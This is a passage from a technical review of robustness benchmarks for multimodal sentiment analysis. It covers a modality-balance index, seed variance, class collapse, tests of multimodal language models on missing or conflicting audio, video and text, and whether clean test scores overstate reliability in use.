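Suppose a model like the text-dominated ones described earlier is right on 85% of clips with everything present, 84% with text and either audio or video, 83% with text alone, 60% with audio and video, and 58% with audio or video alone. Without text, accuracy drops by 25, 27 and 27 points, so c is 27.9. Without audio, it drops by 1, 2 and 27 points, so c is 0.83. Video has the same drops and the same c. Text accounts for 94% of the total c, and the index is 0.90, which is within the range MissBench reports for MOSI.

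Other evidence also fits the printed formula. In MissMAC-Bench, GCNet's F1 on MOSI was 28 points higher with text alone than with audio and video. On IEMOCAP, its accuracy differed by only about 10 points (58.7% against 49.0%). MissBench uses both readings. In a test with only audio and video, GCNet's index rose from 41 to 77, which the paper attributes to "strong dominance of the less-missing modality". That explanation is correct under the printed formula but contradicts the paper's own definition.

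Most likely, the formula produced the scores and the description of the scale is the wrong way round. But the paper does not settle this, and the printed formula may instead contain a simple error. Until Pham and colleagues correct the formula or the description, the index is not a sound basis for calling a model balanced.

Whichever way the index runs, it is also very sensitive to small changes because it divides by the standard deviation. If the made-up model scored 65% with audio and video, 58% with audio alone and 53% with video alone, its average loss without text would still be 26.3 points, but the three drops would vary more and the index would fall from 0.90 to 0.55. Because the index uses the absolute value of c, a modality whose removal improves the score can also count as much as one whose removal harms it.

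Sensitivity of this kind would make scores vary widely between training runs, and the published scores do. On MOSI at the highest missing level, GCNet's index over five runs is 49 ± 31 under shared rates and 80 ± 16 under imbalanced ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 31-point difference between the two scores is only about twice its standard error. Ada2I's index in one condition is 51 ± 36, a range that covers most of the scale.

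### Variation between runs

A model's score also depends on chance. The random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training clips and, usually, which parts of the test clips are removed. This variation is separate from resilience, although papers express both as a standard deviation. Model A's 12.8 comes from the slope of its curve and would not shrink if someone trained the model a hundred times.

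In Pham and colleagues' results, variation between runs grows with the missing rate. Averaged over the six models on MOSI, the standard deviation of accuracy across five runs is 1.7 points at a shared missing rate of 0.3, 2.7 points at 0.5 and 4.1 points at 0.7. MMIN's standard deviation reaches 6.7 points at a rate of 0.7. On MOSEI, which has far more training and test clips, the average is 0.6 points at a rate of 0.3 and 0.8 points at 0.7.

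With five runs per model and a standard deviation of 4.1, the gap between two models must be about five points to be twice its standard error. RedCore and GCNet are 0.6 points apart on MOSI at 0.7, which is too close to rank them. Most of the reversed rankings in the table of averages above are also within this noise. They show that the choice of range can change a published ranking, but they don't show which model is more robust.

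Randomly chosen masks probably account for only part of the variation in a model's score. If each clip in a test keeps one modality at random, a third keep their text on average. Among 656 non-neutral MOSI clips, the number that keep it has a standard deviation of about 12. For a model that is right on 85% of clips with text and 50% of those without, that moves accuracy by about 0.6 points. Giving every model the same masks removes most of this variation from a comparison. A researcher can measure the variation due to masks by training once and testing with many sets of masks, and the variation due to training by training many times and testing with one set.

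More runs don't reduce the margin of error that comes from MOSI's small test set, because every run uses the same clips.

Papers differ widely in how much they report about variation between runs. Li and colleagues, who built Senti-iFusion, used one seed, 1112, for all their tests. With half the clips missing modalities, they report 67.84% accuracy on MOSI against 67.23% for LNLN, a difference of about four clips in a single run. Lin and colleagues average ten seeds but report no spread with the averages.

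Tuning adds variation that seeds do not capture. Jiang and colleagues tried thirty random configurations for each model they reimplemented and kept the best on the validation clips, and Lin and colleagues tried fifty. Another thirty tries could lead to a different configuration, with a different curve. Repeating the whole search several times would measure this effect, but it would multiply the compute required.

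### Catching a collapse into one class

A model that has stopped responding to its input can still have a respectable score. On MOSI, always answering "negative" is right for 57.8% of non-neutral clips, with an F1 of 42.3% (explained in the section on text dominance). In MissBench's results on MOSI at a shared missing rate of 0.7, four of the six models score below 57.8%. An accuracy of 55% looks only slightly worse than one of 61%, but it is lower than the accuracy of always answering "negative".

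A model's average accuracy can rise even if it starts ignoring its input. On MOSI, model A would score below 57.8%, the accuracy of always answering "negative", at the three highest missing rates. If it always answered "negative" at those rates, its average over the ten rates would rise from 65.0% to 67.5%. A researcher who compared only averages would call the change an improvement in robustness.

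Several models showed class bias in the 2025 tests by Li and colleagues. Self-MM labelled most clips weakly negative at a missing rate of 0.9. MISA and DMD gave mostly negative or weakly negative answers, and CubeMLP and LNLN leaned strongly towards particular classes. The researchers think uneven training labels lead models to favour the common classes when they have little evidence.

One collapse in their table is easy to miss. With only audio and video, MISA has an accuracy of 45.5% and an F1 of 59.2%, the second-highest F1 of the six models. With two classes, a weighted F1 can't be that far above accuracy. The two figures match a model that labeled 609 of the 686 test clips positive, if neutral clips count as positive and F1 is computed for the positive class alone. DMD's F1 in the same column is 25.1%, the weighted F1 of a model that always answers "positive". The column therefore mixes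 two definitions of F1, which puts two nearly identical failures 34 points apart.

Some measures expose a collapse better than others. The following values are for the two possible constant predictors on MOSI, without neutral clips.

| Measure | Always "negative" | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 42.3% | 25.1% |
| Macro F1 | 36.6% | 29.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 50.0% |
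| Correlation with ratings | Undefined | Undefined |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of negative and positive clips the model gets right. It is the easiest to interpret because it is the only percentage in the table that is the same for both constants, and it stays the same for any constant answer on any two-class test set.

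Correlation is a useful additional measure, but it can miss a collapse. If a model's outputs were a twentieth of the human rating, minus 0.5, they would correlate perfectly with the ratings even though every one would be negative. A severe test can also hide a collapse on the clips that lost their text if other clips keep theirs, so these checks work best on the damaged clips alone.

The most direct check for collapse is to compare, at each severity, the share of clips the model assigns to its most frequent class with the share human raters assign to that class. A model that answers "negative" for 95% of clips when 58% are negative has collapsed, whatever its accuracy. For models that output a score, the standard deviation of the outputs serves the same purpose, because it shrinks towards zero as the outputs converge. Both measures use predictions the researcher already has, so the model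 doesn't need to be run again.

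## Tests of large language models that take text, audio and video

Most of the models in the tests described so far are small networks trained for a single task. A company that wants to measure sentiment could instead send its clips to a general-purpose multimodal language model, such as Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, with a written instruction. Software converts the transcript, sound and video frames into tokens, the units a language model processes, and the model writes its answer as text. Most of the tests below use these models without extra training on sentiment.

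Testers can tell a prompted model that the video is missing and allow it to answer "not enough evidence", which they can't do with a fusion model. The prompted model also takes ordinary recordings as input, so a test covers every step from the raw sound and picture to the final answer.

### Which tests carry over

| Test for fusion models | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Removing a whole modality | Leave it out, and mention this in the prompt or not |
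| Blur, background sound, wrong transcripts | The same damaged files |
| Erasing some of the words | Delete words, with or without a mark for each gap |
| Zeros or random noise in the features | No direct counterpart |
| Training on damaged clips | Usually impossible for outsiders, who can change only the prompt |

A fusion model has a fixed place for each modality, so testers replace a missing one with zeros. A language model reads all its input as one sequence, and a missing modality shortens that sequence. A black screen or a silent soundtrack is the nearest substitute for zeros, but the model may treat it as content, for example by describing a dark room. A researcher with access to the model's weights could overwrite the video tokens with zeros, but no camera fault would have that effect.

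These models can process speech, so they can still get the words from the soundtrack when the transcript is deleted. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026), which uses clips from MOSI, MOSEI and CH-SIMS among others, therefore gives language models several versions of a clip, including a muted video, the audio alone and the transcript alone. Its fusion models receive extracted features instead.

Changing one modality can also alter another by accident. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *When Audio and Video Mislead* that audio length can change how many video frames reach MiniCPM-o, one of the models they tested.

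Written answers also need scoring rules. *MissRAG* (Pipoli, Saporita and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as wrong if it names more than one sentiment. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) leaves unreadable answers out of the accuracy calculation. If 10 of a model's 100 answers are unreadable and 60 of the other 90 are right, its accuracy is 60% when unreadable answers count as wrong and 67% when they are left out.

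### Conflict and the EmoMM benchmark

Modality conflict occurs when one modality alone suggests a different sentiment from the whole clip. In one clip from *EmoMM*, a person asks "Hey, got a cigarette?" The words are neutral, the voice is mildly positive, and the face is clearly positive. The full clip is also rated clearly positive. A better camera could prevent missing or blurred video but not this conflict, because every modality in the clip is intact.

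The benchmark has 4,000 clips, half from CH-SIMS v2 and half from MOSI. MOSI has no separate ratings for each modality, so five annotators rated its text, audio and silent video in separate passes. These ratings are fairly noisy, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.54. The researchers then sorted all the ratings into five classes, from negative to positive.

A clip is "aligned" if every modality has the same polarity as the full clip, and "conflicting" if at least one does not. By this rule, the neutral words in the cigarette clip make it conflicting, so some of the conflicts are mild. The researchers picked conflicting clips for half of the Chinese sample, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common conflict is. For the missing-modality subset, they made three copies of each clip and removed a different modality from each copy.

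The prompt lists the modalities present, tells the model not to invent the others and asks for one of the five classes, with no option to decline. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | One modality missing | All complete clips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.8 | 49.5 |
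| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.1 | 46.5 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 49.1 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Video-LLaMA2.1 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 25.2 |

The last column is not in the paper. It is calculated from the published overall scores, which are consistent with a test set that has three incomplete copies for every complete clip. The incomplete copies come from both aligned and conflicting clips, so this column is the right baseline for them. Losing one modality lowers the score of Gemini 3 Pro by about 1.4 points, Qwen2.5-Omni by 5.0 and VITA-1.5 by 6.7.

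By the same calculation, only about 270 of the 800 complete test clips are aligned, so Gemini's 3.6-point gap between aligned and conflicting clips is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The missing-modality test is also milder than its name suggests, because every copy keeps either the transcript or the soundtrack, so a model that can process speech always has access to the words. Fusion models that collapsed without text usually couldn't get the words from the audio, because features such as pitch and loudness don't identify words.

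### Whether models neglect the face

The researchers also gave a model, which the text doesn't name, one modality at a time. Accuracy fell between the aligned and the conflicting clips by 16.0% with video alone, 10.4% with text alone and 9.8% with audio alone. They call this pattern Video Contribution Collapse and conclude that video becomes a weak signal, or even noise, when the modalities conflict.

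Part of that fall comes from how the subsets were built. A model that judged every face exactly as the human raters did would be right on all the aligned clips and wrong on every clip where the face disagrees with the overall rating. In the MOSI half, the video ratings agree least with the ratings of the full clips (0.65 on the paper's agreement scale, compared with 0.80 for text). In the CH-SIMS v2 half, the text ratings agree least, but the differences are smaller. Video is therefore probably misleading more often than text, and a drop in video-only accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model is bad at using faces.

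A second measurement largely avoids this problem by using only clips in which exactly one modality contradicts the overall rating. It records the model's accuracy when each modality agrees with that rating. Accuracy was 85.7% when the text agreed and 70.6% when the video did. When one modality was removed so that the remaining two contradicted each other, the figures were 80.6% and 57.8%. The figure for audio was between those for text and video in both tests. The model therefore favoured text over video even when the video matched the overall rating.

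### Measuring each modality's contribution

*EmoMM* also estimates how much each modality contributes to accuracy. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The tester scores the model on every combination of modalities, and then works out how much accuracy rises when a modality joins, averaged over all six orders in which the three could be added. If P is accuracy, and T, A and V are text, audio and video, the contribution of video is

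1/3 × [P(V) − P(none)] + 1/6 × [P(T,V) − P(T)] + 1/6 × [P(A,V) − P(A)] + 1/3 × [P(T,A,V) − P(T,A)].

Each weight is a share of the six possible orders of text, audio and video. Video comes first in two orders, last in two, second after text in one and second after audio in one. The accuracies below are invented and are in per cent.

| None | T | A | V | T and A | T and V | A and V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
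| 20 | 44 | 36 | 30 | 48 | 45 | 40 | 47 |

Video contributes 10/3 + 1/6 + 4/6 − 1/3 = 3.8 points, text 14.8 and audio 8.3. These add up to 27 points, the full gain from no input (20%) to all three modalities (47%), so the shares are 55% for text, 31% for audio and 14% for video.

In *EmoMM*, each modality got about a third of the credit on the aligned clips, but video's share fell from 33.3% to 20.8% on the conflicting clips. Video can get a positive share even when adding it to text and audio makes the model worse. In the invented example, adding it lowers accuracy from 48% to 47%, but video still gets 14% of the credit because it is useful on its own. Adding video also made the model slightly worse on the conflicting clips.

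The shares also depend on the baseline, the score with no input, which the paper doesn't specify. If the baseline in the example were 0% instead of 20%, each modality would gain 6.7 points and video's share would rise from 14% to 22%. Lowering the baseline moves all three shares closer to a third, so shares from two papers are comparable only if both used the same baseline.

### Steering the model's attention

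*EmoMM* attributes the neglect of video partly to the number of video tokens. Most of these tokens show background, so each of the few that cover the face receives little attention. The researchers tested this by using software to find the person in the picture and masking everything else. Adding video to text and audio then raised accuracy on the conflicting clips instead of lowering it.

Their remedy, called CHASE, changes how the model distributes its attention while it is answering.

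1. From the 13th layer on, a small added network, the router, reads the model's internal state and how it currently divides attention among the modalities.
2. The router estimates the probability that the clip contains a conflict and gives each modality a trust weight.
3. If the probability is above 0.7, CHASE picks the four attention heads (parallel units that each weigh the tokens differently) that deviate most from the trust weights and shifts them towards those weights.
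4. It also raises the attention on the most informative video tokens if they are getting too little.

The language model's weights stay the same. The router learns from clips that have a separate rating for each modality. Comparing these with the overall rating shows which modalities agree with it.

CHASE raised Qwen2.5-Omni's overall accuracy by 5.43 points, from 44.53% to 49.96%. Accuracy rose 4.85 points on conflicting clips, 6.03 on clips with a missing modality and 1.14 on aligned clips. However, Qwen's macro F1 on the aligned clips fell from 44.3% to 39.6%, so the model did worse on some of the less common classes. CHASE raised VITA-1.5's overall accuracy by 5.08 points without a similar fall in macro F1.

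The comparison favours CHASE because its router trained on 70% of the benchmark, while the unmodified models had no training on it. Part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to these two datasets. However, random steering scored 45.6% on conflicting clips, slightly below the unmodified model's 46.5%, so the direction of the steering matters. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models they can only query, such as Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.4% overall without modification, higher than either steered model.

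### Audio bias in CA-MER

Emotion-LLaMA relied on audio in the CA-MER test, as described in the section on difficulty tiers. VITA-1.5 has the same bias and was eight points less accurate when only the picture matched the true emotion than when only the sound did.

Han and colleagues also link the bias to the number of tokens, but they tested the link directly. Emotion-LLaMA represents a clip with 256 video tokens and one audio token. They trained further versions with the audio token copied many times, which added no information. As the number of copies grew, accuracy rose on clips where the picture was right and fell on clips where the sound was right. With 256 of each, the bias had reversed. They suggest that the model learns to use the compact audio signal because video information is spread thinly over many tokens.

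MoSEAR adds separate components for visual and non-visual input, and it shifts attention from audio to video only in heads that lean too far towards audio. It uses the same training data as Emotion-LLaMA. In the paper that introduced MoSEAR, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 58.4% where only the picture pointed to the right answer, and from 59.9% to 65.3% where only the sound did. The gap between the two cases shrank from about 12 percentage points to 7.

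*EmoMM* ranks text first and CA-MER stresses audio. The two results are compatible because CA-MER sorts its clips only by picture and sound, and the sound includes the spoken words, so a preference for words would look like a preference for sound. In both tests, video is the neglected modality. How strongly words dominate also depends on the clips. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely measured how clearly the words alone reveal the emotion in a dataset.

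### Missing modalities and the effect of the prompt

Pipoli and colleagues removed one or two modalities from every test clip in MOSI and MOSEI and asked three open models to label each clip negative, neutral or positive. They also tried a longer prompt that lists the modalities present and tells the model to infer the likely content of the missing ones. The table shows accuracy on MOSI, in per cent, for two of the models.

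| Input | OneLLM | OneLLM, longer prompt | VideoLLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.4 | 75.5 | 25.8 |
| Text alone | 75.9 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Text and audio | 73.9 | 79.7 | 43.6 |
| Text and video | 48.5 | 68.7 | 46.1 |
| Audio and video | 40.2 | 44.9 | 10.5 |
| Video alone | 38.3 | 39.5 | 10.2 |
| Audio alone | 41.7 | 42.7 | 4.4 |

Both models score far higher with the transcript alone than with the complete clip, by 48.5 points for VideoLLaMA 2. Many fusion tests are built on the assumption that complete input gives the best possible score, which isn't true for these models. Pipoli and colleagues suggest that general-purpose video software misses the fine facial detail that sentiment models get from landmarks.

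Several of these scores are no better than a constant answer would get. With neutral clips counted, always answering "negative" on MOSI would score 55.2%, and OneLLM beats that by only eight clips on complete input. VideoLLaMA 2 scores 4.37% with audio alone, which is exactly the share of neutral clips and therefore what always answering "neutral" would score.

The prompt also has a large effect on accuracy. For complete clips, the longer prompt adds only that audio, video and text are all present. This gives no information about the speaker, but accuracy rose by 19 points. With text alone on MOSEI, however, the longer prompt lowered OneLLM's accuracy from 58.8% to 47.7%. Clean scores for these models, and any measured losses under corruption, therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

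The full MissRAG method combines the prompt with material from the most similar training clips, which fills in for the missing input. It improved OneLLM in 12 of 14 sentiment tests but VideoLLaMA 2 in only 8 of 14. VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy on MOSI with text alone fell from 74.3% to 40.5%. Pipoli and colleagues explain that the method makes incomplete input resemble complete input, which works worse for this model than text alone.

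### Sound and video from the wrong clip

A modality can also be intact but come from the wrong clip, as when software attaches the wrong recording to a transcript. Kim and colleagues tested this on MELD and IEMOCAP with three open models. They kept the correct transcript and the earlier dialogue, and replaced the audio, the video or both with those from a clip in another conversation.

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MELD was 61.9% with text alone. Adding the matching audio and video raised it by about one point, to 62.8%, while adding audio and video from other clips lowered it by almost four, to 58.2%. All three models were less accurate with swapped audio and video than with the complete clip, on both datasets and in all three random pairings of clips. Accuracy with both swapped was also lower than with text alone in five of the six main comparisons. The exception was MiniCPM-o on IEMOCAP,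 which scored 1.6 points higher with the swapped audio and video.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much these models respond to audio and video. Swapping both changed 19% of Qwen's answers on MELD and 42% of Baichuan-Omni's. Some of those changes corrected errors or replaced one wrong answer with another, so accuracy changed by less than these percentages. A swapped soundtrack also contains different words, so the test can't separate the effects of a misleading tone of voice and misleading words.

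The other two models, Baichuan-Omni and MiniCPM-o, were right on 36.6% and 44.5% of complete MELD clips, below the 48.1% that a model can get by always giving the same answer. Their weighted F1 scores are higher than a constant answer's, so they did respond to the input, but a small loss from such a low starting point is weak evidence of robustness.

### Declining to answer

The most detailed test of whether these models decline to answer when they should covers objects and events, not emotions. Al Nazi and colleagues built clips in which the video, audio and text all matched, such as a barking dog, and then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each multiple-choice question includes an option to decline. People judged whether the evidence in each case was good enough to answer the question.

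When the researchers replaced all three modalities, people judged that declining to answer was right in about 98% of cases. With simple prompts on the computer-generated clips, Gemini 2.0 declined in only 81% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 in 60% and VideoLLaMA 2 in 15%. When the researchers replaced two modalities, the remaining one was usually enough, and people declined in only about 1% of cases. Gemini 2.0 declined too often, in 44%.

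The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When two of a clip's modalities were replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Telling models to reason step by step usually made them decline to answer at a rate closer to people's, but it also raised their confidence. With Gemini 2.0, it instead cut the share of fully replaced clips on which the model declined to answer from 81% to 51%.

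A sentiment version of this test would need people to rate the damaged clips, because the original raters had the full recordings. It would also need a score that gives credit for declining to answer when that is reasonable. Suppose model A answers all 100 damaged clips and gets 60 right, while model B declines 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right. A has more correct answers, but B is right on 80% of the clips it answers, compared with 60% for A. B is the better choice if a person can review the clips it declines.

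### Current models and the question of training data

*Face Is Not All You Need* tested some of the newest commercial models with published results on damaged emotion clips. On its 2,000 clips covering seven emotions, Gemini 3.1 Flash had the best F1 at 46.6%, followed by GPT-5-mini at 33.5% and GPT-5.4-nano at 26.2%. When facial detail was poor, removing the sound lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash's weighted F1 from 49.8% to 37.3% and Qwen3.5-27b's from 46.8% to 30.8%.

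The paper also grades the models' written reasoning and concludes that they describe what is in a clip better than they infer the emotion. Qwen3.5-plus did the grading, but it was also one of the seven models tested and got the highest mark for description. Its marks closely match those of three human experts on a sample of 173 answers, but the F1 scores are safer for comparing models because they don't depend on the grader.

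All the GPT and Gemini models in that test are small, cheap versions. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude on noisy or incomplete sentiment clips. The closest substitute is Gemini 3 Pro's results in *EmoMM*, which cover missing and conflicting modalities but not noise. There also appears to be no robustness curve showing how any general-purpose model performs on this task as blur or background sound increases in steps, as in OpenVNA. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks with clean input can't show whether a model still combines its evidence correctly once one channel is degraded.

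A language model's training data may include MOSI's test clips, or even their ratings, because the videos and labels have been public since 2016. Pipoli and colleagues note a similar overlap for VideoLLaMA 2, which had trained on data from MUSIC-AVQA, one of their question-answering tests. There appears to be no published check for such overlap with MOSI, MOSEI or CH-SIMS. Gemini 3 Pro's 56% accuracy on *EmoMM* makes wholesale memorisation of the labels unlikely, but it doesn't rule out partial exposure.

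*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about characters' motives, checked for memorisation by comparing scores on the original wording with scores on a reworded version, where a model that had memorised the text should do worse. The paper found only small differences, and it notes that nobody can fully exclude contamination without access to the training data. Testers could run the same check on MOSI by paraphrasing the transcripts while keeping their sentiment. The result would also affect how to read robustness scores, because a model that had memorised each sentence's label would appear robust by keeping its score when the video was removed.

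## Does a clean test score overstate reliability? The argument step by step

Papers on robust sentiment models often open with the same argument, compressed into a sentence or two. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Clean test scores come from complete, curated inputs.
2. Inputs in use are often degraded.
3. Models do worse on degraded inputs.
4. The clean score does not reveal how much worse.
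5. So the clean score overstates how reliable a model is in use.

Wu and colleagues write that the performance of leading models "decreases sharply, when deployed in the real world." Their evidence comes from MOSI clips transcribed by speech recognisers. This is closer to real use than testing on hand-made transcripts, but it isn't a test of a deployed product.

A clean score overstates accuracy if degraded inputs occur and models handle them worse (premises 2 and 3). Under premise 4, a reader who knows this still can't correct for it.

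### Curated clips

The first premise is the safest. MOSEI's judges rejected about a third of the videos they checked, and an expert transcribed every MOSI video. Preparing the data can remove more faults. *AffWild Net and Aff-Wild Database* (2019) reports that a face detector cut a set of videos of faces filmed in everyday conditions from 564,578 frames to 507,208. The project considered this loss of about 10% good enough to continue. Testing a model on the remaining frames leaves out every frame on which the detector failed.

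One objection is that benchmark clips already have natural faults. Cambria, Hazarika and colleagues (2017) point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* that review videos often cut away from the speaker's face to pictures of products. MOSI also includes videos recorded with cheap microphones and uneven lighting, so a clean MOSI score already reflects some of these faults. But they affect the sound and picture, which most models barely use. Most of the score comes from the transcript, which people corrected by hand.

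Cambria and colleagues acknowledged that live video would not come with a manual transcript, but they thought automatic transcription was easy enough to take its place. Five years later, the three speech recognisers that Wu and colleagues tried on MOSI had word error rates between 24% and 38%.

### How often inputs are degraded

Evidence for the second premise is thinner, because benchmarks seldom report how often faults occur outside the benchmark. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) reports how often RetinaFace, a face detector, found no face in recordings of students giving talks. Li and colleagues compared the word error rates of speech recognisers on several kinds of speech. The table shows their figures for Whisper large-v2, which had the lowest error rate on all four datasets.

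| Material | Fault | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student talks, camera facing the presenter | No face found | 2.3% of frames |
| Student talks, eye-tracker's scene camera | No face found | 1.1% of frames |
| Aff-Wild, everyday video | Frame lost at face detection | 10.2% of frames |
| IEMOCAP, acted dialogue | Word errors | 12.3% |
| MSP-Podcast, podcasts | Word errors | 15.0% |
| MOSI, YouTube reviews | Word errors | 18.7% |
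| MELD, scenes from *Friends* | Word errors | 30.5% |

The first three rows use different detectors on different material, so the gap between 2% and 10% may come from either. A rate per frame also doesn't tell us the rate per clip. If 2.3% of frames have no face, every clip might have a few frames without one, which would do little harm, or 2.3% of clips might have no face at all. In the student talks, the average video had no detected face in 2.1% of frames, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Since no video can be below 0%, a spread that wide means most videos had almost no frames without a detected face and a few had many more.

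These rates come from talks, web videos, podcasts and acted scenes. Call centres, telehealth appointments and cars have different microphones, cameras and lighting, so their rates could be well above or below those in the table. A company that plans to use a sentiment model in one of these settings needs to count the faults in its own recordings.

Whether inputs are "often" degraded also depends on what counts as degraded. At the podcasts' word error rate of 15%, a 12-word clip has an 86% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent (1 − 0.85¹² = 0.86). But most of these errors are harmless, since Wu and colleagues traced the damage mainly to misheard sentiment words. The second premise is therefore true almost everywhere for small faults, but how often serious ones occur depends on the product.

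### Whether artificial faults exaggerate the loss

The third premise has the most evidence, since nearly every test in the earlier sections found lower scores on degraded input. However, most of those tests damaged the input artificially, so a defender of clean scores could argue that real faults are milder, because microphones don't replace words at random.

At noise intensity 5, Jiang and colleagues replaced each token in half the clips with a probability of 0.5, so about 25% of all tokens were wrong. Several real speech recognisers have roughly similar error rates on the same dataset.

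| Source of the errors on MOSI | Share of words wrong | Fall in two-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, eight models | 25% | 7.8 to 11.2 points |
| iFlytek | 23.9% | 2.8 points |
| Whisper tiny | 27.3% | 3.2 points |
| HuBERT large | 28.9% | 5.6 points |
| IBM | 29.7% | 5.4 points |

Artificial errors did about two to three times as much damage as real ones. Some of the difference has other causes, since Jiang and colleagues also added noise to the audio and video, concentrated the wrong words in half the clips, and used different models. But random replacement is also a poor imitation of a recogniser's mistakes, as the section on noise explained, so it plausibly exaggerates the loss.

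On clear speech, replacing human transcripts with a good speech recogniser's output may not lower a model's score. Li and colleagues tested a text-only model on MSP-Podcast, which has more than 100,000 utterances rated for how pleasant the speaker's emotion is, the dimension closest to sentiment. The model's concordance correlation coefficient, a version of correlation that also penalises outputs with the wrong average or spread, was 0.524 with human transcripts and 0.526 with Whisper large-v2. It fell to 0.465 with the worst recogniser, which got 40% of the words wrong. Li and colleagues also cite two older studies with error rates of about 30%. Emotion recognition accuracy fell by less than 3% in one, on recordings of children, and by nearly 10% in the other, on IEMOCAP.

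Artificial tests can also understate how much performance drops when data is missing. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* removes words after BERT has processed the sentence, when the vectors for the remaining words already contain information about the deleted ones. The paper warns that its scores therefore overstate performance when words are truly lost. Its stricter check deletes the words before BERT processes the sentence, but covers only the validation clips.

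Noise might also change what people hear in a clip, so a model's "error" could be a reasonable answer to the noisy version. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021), a study of emotion recognition from speech, identified which background and synthetic noises leave people's judgements unchanged. Models were still "extremely brittle" under many kinds of noise. Training on noisy speech helped, but performance remained significantly lower when the training and test noise differed. This is good evidence that the errors come from the models rather than the labels. But the researchers added the noise to existing recordings, so the study doesn't settle how natural noise compares.

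A direct test would record the same people saying the same sentences in a quiet room and on a busy street, then mix street noise into the quiet recordings and compare the two losses. Lin and colleagues do not plan to include this test in the next version of MissMAC-Bench. They plan to add misspellings, muted sound, background noise, black screens and blur, which would broaden the benchmark but are still simulations.

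One result goes against the premise that models do much worse without text. *Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations* reports that a model called MRCF reaches an F1 of 84.47% on MOSI from audio and video alone, about as high as many models score on complete clips. The best of the 26 methods that Lin and colleagues tested without text reached 58.0%. If MRCF's score holds up, a model can do almost as well without the transcript. But MRCF's audio features may encode the words, in which case the test never removed them. Testing it with features that measure only pitch, loudness and similar qualities would show which explanation is right.

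The third premise is sound for lost or badly garbled transcripts, but weak for small transcription errors on clear speech and for lost video on datasets like MOSI, where video adds little to the score.

### Whether clean rankings survive

If the models with the best clean scores also did best on damaged input, a clean score would at least help a buyer choose. The results that Lin and colleagues published for MissMAC-Bench make it possible to test this. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

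ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For F1 on MOSI, with 25 methods using BERT, the sum of d² is 2,600.5, so ρ = 1 − 15,603 / 15,600, or almost exactly zero. The table shows this and three similar calculations, none of which is in the paper. Each compares the ranking on complete clips with the ranking at a missing rate (MR) of 0.7, when every clip has lost two modalities.

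| Dataset | Score used for the ranking | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | F1 | 25 | 0.00 |
| MOSEI | F1 | 26 | 0.18 |
| MOSI | Correlation with human ratings | 25 | 0.71 |
| MOSEI | Correlation with human ratings | 20 | 0.23 |

Models' F1 ranking on clean data is almost no help in predicting their ranking when much of the input is missing. MissModal and TFR-Net score 86.0% and 86.3% on complete MOSI clips, but 52.8% and 64.1% at a missing rate of 0.7.

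However, the MOSI methods keep much of their order when ranked by correlation with human ratings (third row). MissModal has a higher correlation than TFR-Net at MR = 0.7 (0.452 against 0.400). Its F1 is low largely because it predicts "positive" when it has no text, which is the wrong default for MOSI. When most transcripts are missing, the F1 ranking depends partly on which label each method predicts by default.

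So the objection that clean scores carry some information about robustness has merit on MOSI. However, the 0.71 falls to 0.53 without the four weak methods that do badly in both conditions. With so few methods, all four figures are imprecise, and each is compatible with a true value of 0.4. The rankings should also agree better at lower missing rates, since they are identical at a rate of zero.

Even if the methods ranked in the same order on complete and incomplete clips, their clean scores would not show how much each one loses when data is missing. The 21 stronger methods have correlations between 0.741 and 0.806 on complete MOSI clips, and between 0.242 and 0.494 at MR = 0.7. On MOSEI, GMD falls from 0.784 to 0.295, while MPLMM falls only from 0.761 to 0.554.

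Published scores can also be too high because of how researchers choose checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues, whose test erases part of every modality, pick the best checkpoint separately for each type of measure, which they say captures peak performance. A model's accuracy and its mean absolute error may therefore come from different versions, but a product runs only one version, which may not achieve both scores.

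### Expected accuracy in use

The section on summary numbers weighted a model's score at each missing rate by how common that rate is. The same average works for any mix of conditions. If f(c) is the share of clips that arrive in condition c, and A(c) is the model's accuracy in that condition, the expected accuracy in use, A(use), is the sum of f(c) × A(c) over all conditions. The clean score overstates it by

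A(clean) − A(use) = sum over all conditions of f(c) × [A(clean) − A(c)].

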